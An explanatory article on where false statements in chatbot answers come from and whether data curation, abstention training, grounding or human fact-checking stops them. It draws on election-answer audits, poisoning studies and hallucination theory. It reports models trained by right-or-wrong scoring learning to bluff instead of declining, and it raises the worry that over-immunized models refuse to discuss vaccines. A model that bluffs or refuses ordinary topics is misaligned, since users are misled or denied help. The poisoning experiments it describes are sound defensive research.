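# Human fact-checking of AI output versus preventing misinformation at its source in model training

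## How false statements reach AI answers and where they can be stopped

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a question, as do the AI Overviews above Google's search results. Much of what these systems write is true, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the rest. An answer may contain a dozen claims, meaning single statements that can be checked as true or false, and nothing on the screen shows which one is wrong.

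People can try to reduce the harm through prevention or checking. Prevention is any measure that takes effect before the reader sees the answer, such as choosing and cleaning the text a model learns from, training it to answer differently, or giving it documents to answer from. Checking means verifying an answer after the model has produced it, whether this is done by a reader, a professional fact-checker or software. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) draws a similar distinction for communication researchers between the supply of false AI statements (how systems generate them) and the demand for them (how people interpret and react to them).

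### How a model comes to give an answer

In pretraining, the first stage, developers repeatedly adjust the model until it can predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model picks up a good deal of knowledge in the process, because facts affect which words come next. For example, a sentence about the capital of France continues with "Paris" far more often than with "Lyon". The knowledge gained this way extends only to the date of the most recent text.

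Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples of good replies, on ratings of its own replies, or with automatic rewards for correct results. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and, if the training goes well, declines some of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

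Retrieval happens later still, when somebody asks a question. Software searches the web or a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. Grounding means having the model answer from those documents. It usually happens when the question is asked, which may be months after training, but it still counts as prevention because it happens before anyone reads the answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a related arrangement in which ChatGPT is to display information from Democracy Works, a partner organisation, when Americans ask about polling places or registration. This requires no retraining and no checking by the reader.

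### Five sources of error

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about Wexcombe County, an invented place, and gets five things wrong.

| Source of the error | The chatbot's claim | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | The courthouse stands on a Civil War battlefield. | There was no battle. A tourist brochure started the story and hundreds of websites copied it. |
| Hallucination | County clerk Dora Pell was born on March 14. | Pell was born in October. One newspaper notice gives the date. |
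| Fact gone out of date | Voters can register up to 15 days before an election. | The deadline moved to 30 days after the model's training ended. |
| False retrieved document | Residents can vote by text message. | A satirical website ran the story on April 1. |
| True document misread | Polls close at 7 p.m. on election day. | The county's page lists 7 p.m. for early voting and 8 p.m. for election day. |

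The battlefield error is a learned falsehood, a false statement that the model repeats because its training data contained it. It is the only one of the five errors caused by dirty data, so data curation (selecting, removing, reweighting or rewriting training text) could stop it if somebody recognises the legend as false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that post-training can also reduce some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A county legend is a less likely target than a famous conspiracy theory. Grounding could correct the error or reinforce it, depending on whether the search finds a historian's account or the brochure's many copies. A reader who checks by searching runs the same risk and may end up more convinced of the legend.

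Dora Pell's birthday is different because no website ever gave the wrong date. A hallucination, in the narrow sense, is a plausible false statement that the model produces without having read it anywhere. Kalai and colleagues give a real example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. Data curation can't stop such an error because there is no false text to remove, and Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free training text would leave some errors. Post-training could stop the claim by teaching abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Grounding could also stop it if the newspaper notice is online and the search finds it.

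Many writers use "hallucination" for any confident falsehood from a model, including one it copied. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term. The broad sense is harmless in conversation, but it groups copied falsehoods with invented ones, and developers need different tools to fix each.

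The registration deadline was correct when the model was trained and changed afterward, so filtering the training data for false statements would not have caught it. Training on newer text corrects the claim until the rule changes again. Abstention is a weak defence, since every page in the training data may have agreed on 15 days, which gives the model little basis for uncertainty. Grounding the answer in search results is the natural remedy, as long as the search returns the county's current page and not an old one. This is a large problem for elections. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, mail-ballot procedures and polling places differ by state, county and precinct, and change with every election cycle.

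Grounding can introduce errors such as the false claim about voting by text message. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview made a similar error when it presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, a case Shao uses to open the discussion of AI errors. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented this error, because the system retrieved the satirical page while answering the question. Developers can restrict the search to trusted sites, such as those of election offices, or train the model to rely less on odd documents. A checker who compares the answer only with the cited page will find that they match, and needs a second source to learn that the story was a joke.

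Clicking on the citation does expose the error in the polling hours. The county's page was true, current and official, so neither data curation nor a better choice of sources would have prevented the error. Post-training might have, by improving how accurately the model reads long pages. Otherwise, a person or program has to catch the error by testing citation support, that is, whether the cited source says what the answer claims it says. States United mentions a study that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, in which Google's AI Overviews frequently gave answers that their sources did not support. Müller and colleagues observe that a citation is easier to display than to verify, so readers may not notice such errors.

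An outsider often cannot tell from a chatbot's answer where an error came from. If the chatbot gives last year's deadline, for example, the old date may have come from pretraining or from an old page that its search returned.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

A test of seven AI products in the autumn of 2026 gives an idea of how often such errors reach the public. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned the test from the consultancy Dewey Square Group. The consultancy's researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them word for word to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports the interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close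 races.

In the October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, turning up on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. One answer usually makes several claims, so the share of individual claims that are false when they reach the reader is probably lower than these percentages.

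According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

NPR, the American public radio network, reported the findings on November 2. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method. The researchers had done part of their work through an API, which lets programs send questions to a model without using the consumer app. Anthropic's spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it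 had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, did not contest the figures in its statement to NPR and said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the app's default instructions are themselves a form of prevention, and a test that bypasses them doesn't measure what voters see. The nonprofit did look into this, though its comparison was internal. The dispute affects Claude's place in the ranking much more than the overall finding that voters were getting wrong answers. If the seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, leaving Claude out would lower the average from about 14% to about 11%.

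The 14% error rate applies to questions about voting, not to chatbots in general. Voting questions are hard because the rules vary by place and go out of date. They are also a small part of chatbot use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts elections and voting at about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app. The 14% figure also combines outdated answers with those that were never right. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies online information, counted them separately and found 6% of responses to its general English questions outdated and another 6% inaccurate. ISD chose its states partly for recent changes to their election rules, so outdated answers were probably more common than they would have been elsewhere. Even so, a substantial share of the errors on this subject seems to be outdated answers like the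 Wexcombe deadline, which cleaner training data would not fix.

### The case for prevention and the case for checking

The argument for prevention is mostly about reach. When a developer removes a falsehood from the training data, or connects a chatbot to an official list of polling places, every later reader benefits without extra effort. The work has to be repeated for a new model, and a source page has to be updated when a deadline changes. Reach matters a lot for Google's AI Overviews, whose audience Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put at more than 2 billion people, who may not realise that AI wrote the answers. Someone who mistakes an AI summary for an ordinary search result has no particular reason to check it. Hallucinations have also become less common, a sign that prevention works, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a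 press release for the report by Bengio and colleagues.

A human checker can catch a false statement without knowing what caused it. Every preventive measure misses at least one of the Wexcombe claims, but a person with the county's current voting page open would catch the wrong deadline, the text-message vote and the wrong closing time. Checkers can also be independent of the developer, which otherwise evaluates its own work. Outsiders, not developers, showed voters that one product was wrong three times as often as another. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for such monitoring to be continuous, so that policymakers and the public can see how AI systems affect politics and have a say in it. But the nonprofit published its October figures only eight days before the election, too late for anyone who had already trusted a chatbot's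 deadline and missed the real one.

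## Choosing and cleaning the training data

Data curation takes effect earlier than any other kind of prevention, and it is the natural remedy for learned falsehoods such as the Wexcombe battlefield. Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but in their published recipes they do so because the text is repetitive, garbled or uninformative, and rarely because it is false. Software can detect bad writing much more easily than false statements.

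### From crawled pages to training text

Training sets usually begin with a crawl, an automated copy of web pages. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots dating back to 2007, and some companies run their own crawlers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and reliable sites do this far more often than unreliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally respect these files, so the raw text may be getting worse before anyone starts to clean it. Any such decline is hard to estimate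 because the study examined permissions, not the contents of any training set.

Companies tend to treat their cleaning methods as trade secrets, so the best-documented example is an older one, an English dataset called FineWeb, released in 2024 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and how much text remained after it, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

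| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Remove adult sites, pages not in English and badly repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply rules about punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Keep only pages that score well for educational value | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

The second step can reduce the number of copied falsehoods. The software looks for pages that are at least 75% alike and keeps one of them at random, so if hundreds of websites had pasted in the Wexcombe brochure, a single copy might remain. Websites that retold the legend in their own words would all stay. The software might also keep outdated information, such as a county's old voting page when the new one differs only in the deadline. Removing more duplicates doesn't always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed them across all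 96 snapshots at once, the text that remained from a 2013 snapshot was worse than the text they had removed. They went back to treating each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset many times.

The FineWeb team had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. The team used these ratings to train a classifier, a much smaller program that sorts text into categories, and ran it over all of FineWeb. Pages that scored 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Test models trained on the educational pages scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 33% for those trained on ordinary FineWeb.

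These ratings may raise accuracy indirectly, since a textbook probably contains fewer errors than a rumour site. But they measure educational value, so a clear, well-organised page about the battle of Wexcombe, with dates and a map, could easily score 4. The county's bare list of polling hours would probably score lower. The classifier did thin out pages about law, business and places. Other classifiers rate different pages highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares FineWeb-Edu's classifier with one that gives high scores to informative text, and finds only 368 websites in common among the top 1,000 of each.

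Developers can also weight sources, such as by showing a model an encyclopedia several times and a gossip forum once. They can also have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes clutter but makes falsehoods better written too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the planting of slanted claims on public web pages. Standard filters let the planted text through about as often as ordinary comments, and about two thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting. Later training on clean examples of good answers removed most of the claims' effect on the larger test models, although even those were tiny by current standards.

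AI-written text also enters training sets unintentionally. If someone publishes a chatbot's hallucination and a crawler copies the page, another model can learn the falsehood, and none of FineWeb's steps would prevent this.

### How long it would take people to read it

FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words, so reading the whole dataset once, without looking anything up, would take about 375,000 working years. FineWeb-Edu alone would take 32,500.

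People can review a sample by hand. At two minutes a page, a team of 100 would need about a month to read the 460,000 pages that Llama 3 rated. Two minutes may be enough to tell whether a page is educational, but checking whether it is true takes longer. At an hour a page, the same team would need more than two years. So people can only label samples, and a filter trained on their labels has to classify the rest.

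### Whether a filter can recognise falsehood

Such a filter may learn to recognise a publisher's style instead of false content. In many collections of real and fake news, the fake stories come from one group of publishers and the real ones from another, so a classifier can score well by style alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on a widely used collection of this kind fell to near-chance accuracy when tested on short claims from a different source. The change from articles to short claims may explain part of the drop. A fairer test would use true and false articles from the same publisher, with stories it later retracted, for example, as the false ones.

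Large language models can use their own knowledge to judge a text. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed false passages to a range of models and asked whether each was misinformation. On simple factual errors about things the models already knew, GPT-4o caught 91%, Llama 3 70B caught 75% and the small Qwen2.5-7B caught 14%. These models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do better. The bigger problem is that the test counted only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%.

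False alarms matter a great deal in a training filter because most text is true. Suppose 1% of pages are false, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 pages, it removes 90 false pages and 495 true ones, or more than five true pages for every false one.

Rating whole sources takes less work than judging every page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses the same ratings but warns that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A source can also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. For example, a county tourist board may give the right opening hours for a local museum but the wrong account of a local battle. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with identifying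 this as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating.

A developer who doesn't want to delete a doubtful source can label it instead, so that the model learns where each text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then leave it out for the last 10% so that the model also works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Adding quality scores made no noticeable difference. Labels can also make models worse at handling short prompts, at least when the training data is in artificial languages, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found.

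These results concern general performance, and a model that learns faster does not necessarily repeat fewer falsehoods. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested reliability more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements marked with one of two meaningless tags. The rest of the training data confirmed the statements with the first tag and contradicted those with the second. When the model later saw new statements, it absorbed those with the first tag more readily. The difference was small, and the model still absorbed some of the unreliable statements. But it had learned to favour the more reliable source from its agreement with other text, without anyone rating the sources.

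Models trained on contradictory data can sometimes learn to prefer the correct version without any labels. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time, while much smaller models did no better than chance. Errors that follow a consistent pattern may be harder to weed out because, unlike random errors, they agree with one another. The Wexcombe legend would be such an error, since every copy gives the same battle on the same site.

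### How little false text can matter

Even a good filter would leave some false text behind, and a little may be enough to do damage. In *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. The model's harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while its scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. If medical misinformation made up 0.1% of a training set, a filter would have to remove 99% of that misinformation just to reach the level in this experiment.

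The misinformation was deliberate and concentrated on medicine, so the scattered mistakes on ordinary web pages may do less harm. The unchanged benchmark scores are still worrying, because developers use such scores to decide whether their data is good. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

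Alber and colleagues also built an automated screen that compares the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. It is a form of checking, because it works on the model's answers and does not change the training data.

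Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that asking a model about a fact can be a misleading way to test for damage from false training data. They trained eight open models further on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained comparison copies on the true versions. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

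In a game, a simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. With answers from the falsely trained models, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with answers from the truthfully trained copies. It chose the right capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, so the false training also caused some errors that nobody had planted.

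Later training on correct facts corrected the models' answers more reliably than their decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu gave this training to models whose training data had contained false statements in place of the true ones. The models went back to favouring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they led the program to the right card only 10.8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from blind guessing. Copies that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same training on correct facts.

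This result comes from three runs with one model. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to how falsehoods occur on the web, corrected models still scored 82.7%. The experiments do show that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make a wrong decision later.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Of 36 answers about the fires from a model trained on the posts, 15 stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183.

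The wording of the posts mattered more than the figure they gave. In a follow-up experiment, models trained on passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still repeated the false story in 58.3% of responses. A filter that compared figures with police records would have passed those passages. However, the original posts made up 1.76% of the training text, well over a thousand times the share that Alber and colleagues used.

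### What filtering costs

Filtering training data takes little computation compared with training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone build a weapon, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. Most documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a classifier trained partly on experts' labels judged the others. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, with no measurable loss on unrelated ones.

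Finding a good cleaning method takes more computing than applying it. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 processor-hours to train the more than 70 test models they needed to compare cleaning methods, but 6,000 to score all of FineWeb for educational value.

The result does not carry over directly to false statements, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered by topic, and topics have their own vocabulary. A page that says a vaccine causes a disease uses much the same words as a page that refutes the claim, so a blocklist would flag both. Someone would first have to build a working truth filter, though running it might still take only modest resources.

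Filtering also has no effect on the documents a model receives after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. A filtered model could therefore draw a correct answer from the county's current voting page, but it could also draw a false one from the satirical story about voting by text message.

They also added false text about biology, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to recover, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. They suspect it failed because the documents, which an AI model had altered one at a time, did not present a coherent false belief. If so, the result fits the mathematics experiments, in which a model could partly discount errors that were inconsistent with each other.

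### Training on labelled falsehoods

Developers can show a model falsehoods with a label and a correction instead of hiding them. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, call this model immunization. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They then mixed the pairs with truthful questions and answers, so that the pairs made up 5% of the mixture. Since the training takes place after pretraining, the method combines data curation with post-training.

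Four small open models improved on both main tests. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The share of 200 unfamiliar false claims that they rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%, while their general knowledge barely changed. The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Increasing the share of claims in the training data brought little further improvement. In one model, raising it from 10% to 20% increased the rejection rate by 1.5 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points.

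Like the misinformation test by Peng and colleagues, the rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that distrusted everything would do very well on it. The gain on TruthfulQA suggests that the models learned more than distrust, but Raza and colleagues warn that a heavily immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a better way to detect indiscriminate distrust. It trains models to decline requests based on fabricated messages, and pairs each fabricated message with a genuine one that calls for the same action.

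Raza and colleagues also acknowledge that new falsehoods appear faster than anyone can add them to a collection, and that fact-checking is scarce in many languages. Their method of preventing misinformation depends on people having already checked the claims.

### Objections to filtering for truth

People disagree about what is true, and some claims that look false turn out to be right. Raza and colleagues would limit their method to claims that have been thoroughly discredited, with extra human oversight for contested ones. This is sensible, but it means the method would help mostly with famous falsehoods. A local legend that no fact-checker has examined would stay in the data, as would any claim that experts still disagree about.

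Someone also has to decide what to remove, and at present the developer does. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies say they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. Unless the law requires disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter for falsehoods has also removed unpopular opinions. Handing the decision to an outside rating service would make the standard public, but one organisation's standard would still apply to every user of the model.

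Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. A historian's article that debunks the battle of Wexcombe has to describe the battle, so a crude filter would delete it along with the brochure. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents from the final stage of training. Adding a classifier as a second step reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Even a perfect filter would leave the model with no knowledge of the legend, and therefore unable to rebut it when a user brings it up. Labels and corrections avoid this problem, which is perhaps the best argument for them.

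A truth filter also can't catch facts that change later, such as the Wexcombe registration deadline. Publication dates might help. *MAPLE* (2026) finds a modest but consistent benefit from keeping geographic labels on news articles during pretraining, and suggests that a model could learn from dates to give different answers for different years. With dates, a model might give the newest deadline in its training data, or mention that deadlines change.

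## Training a model to decline when it does not know

Filtering the training data can't prevent invented facts such as Dora Pell's birthday. Developers can instead use post-training to teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer, but they have had very uneven success. In autumn 2026, some leading models almost never gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one, while others did so at least half the time.

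### Why true training text still leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues start from a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is simpler than answering questions. The model classifies a statement as either valid or an error. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume in their proof is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid.

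A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write. If there are 1,000 plausible errors, the cut-off is one in 1,000. The model accepts any statement to which it gives a higher probability and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often such a model writes something false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

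The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. The next term is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text. It is the difference between the shares of training statements and of the model's own statements that lie above the cut-off. If a model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least 19.5% minus δ of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

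The formula follows from how a model assigns probability to statements. A model that accepts a false statement has given it a fairly high probability, so it will also write that statement fairly often. A model that rejects a true statement has given it too little probability. Because probabilities add up to 100%, the missing part must have gone to other statements. The two correction terms limit how much of it can have gone to valid ones, and the rest has gone to errors. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

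### Facts that appear only once

A model's performance on the test depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but counting letters is harder. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts them reliably. However, reasoning cannot help a model work out Dora Pell's birthday if it never learned the date.

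For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete limit. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The birthdays that appear once matter because they indicate how many others never appeared at all, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday notices in a stack of newspapers are about people who appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next notices will probably be about people who are not in the stack. The model's errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once, since it may have memorised those.

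The exact theorem is weaker than the 20% rule suggests when there is little data. It subtracts δ, a small term for the number of possible dates, and (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to less than 8%. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one.

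The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and written in one way, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Real training text is messier and contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make models produce more false statements.

The most important assumption is good calibration. Pretraining tends to produce it, because a model that gave too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off could improve its predictions by raising all their probabilities. A model can escape the theorem by being poorly calibrated. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it imitates its training text very badly, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues also imagine a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines everything else.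 They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

This is a good reply to the claim that language models can never stop hallucinating, but neither way of avoiding hallucination would make a useful chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work that finds a trade-off between avoiding errors and producing a wide range of valid text. In practice, developers have to get a model to decline questions it can't answer without also declining many that it can.

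### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines when it doesn't know, it scores 60. If it always guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 false statements. Under this scoring, guessing instead of declining never lowers the score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

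Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to bluff. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

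The mathematics is beyond dispute, but the tests' influence on developers is harder to establish, because companies choose their own training rewards and need not copy a public test's scoring.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed fix is to announce a confidence threshold, t, as part of each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or three points. (Kalai and colleagues print two for this threshold, but their formula gives three.)

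If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model that is 60% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should decline. If it is 90% sure, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
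| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Some school exams and older AI tests already deduct points for wrong answers. The proposal is new in telling the model the threshold and building the penalty into the main tests. When the penalty is secret, a cautious or bold model may score well or badly depending on a number it was not given. Disclosing the penalty lets a model adjust how often it answers, so one model can be the best at every threshold. Testers can also compare its answers at different thresholds to see whether it becomes more careful.

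The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time will answer at the 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Two findings give some reason for optimism. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are correct. But GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model for its answers, so post-training can also damage the signal that abstention relies on.

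A developer can use the same points as a training reward. But if the penalty for wrong answers is large, a model that gets most practice questions wrong would score highest by declining all of them, and might then never learn to answer the ones it could get right.

Another option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Under a common rule called the Brier score, a model that states a confidence of q loses (1 − q)² points if it is right and q² if it is wrong. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60% and 0.33 by stating 90%. The model loses least on average when it states its actual chance of being right, and readers can then decide how much doubt they will accept. The developer still has to reward correct answers too, since a model could otherwise avoid any loss by giving absurd answers and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and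 colleagues point to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) as an example of work on training models to reason about their uncertainty. They also warn that numbers can sound unnatural, for example when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. An answer such as "sometime in autumn" may be more useful than a made-up date or a refusal.

### Training on what the model already knows

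*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on verified facts was not the best way to make three small open models truthful. The researchers had each model write ten biographies of each of about 7,200 people, then split the biographies into single claims. One filter kept the claims that the person's Wikipedia page supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, which they had checked automatically against Wikipedia.

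An AI model merged the surviving claims into a new biography. If none survived, the researchers substituted a refusal. They trained the original model on these texts and tested it on 932 new people. For comparison, they trained copies on text from Wikipedia itself. The results for Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, were as follows.

| Training text | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer | Requests declined |
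|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own biographies, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own biographies, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own biographies, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The training text that was probably less accurate produced the more accurate model. This is likely because Wikipedia contains many facts that the model has never learned. Training it to write them out teaches it to make statements for which it has no basis, and it then does the same for people it knows nothing about. Training on verified text can even make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, on Wikipedia's summaries of books and films, the share of its claims about other plots that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8%. Training it instead on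 its own summaries, filtered by the probe, raised the share to 59.2%.

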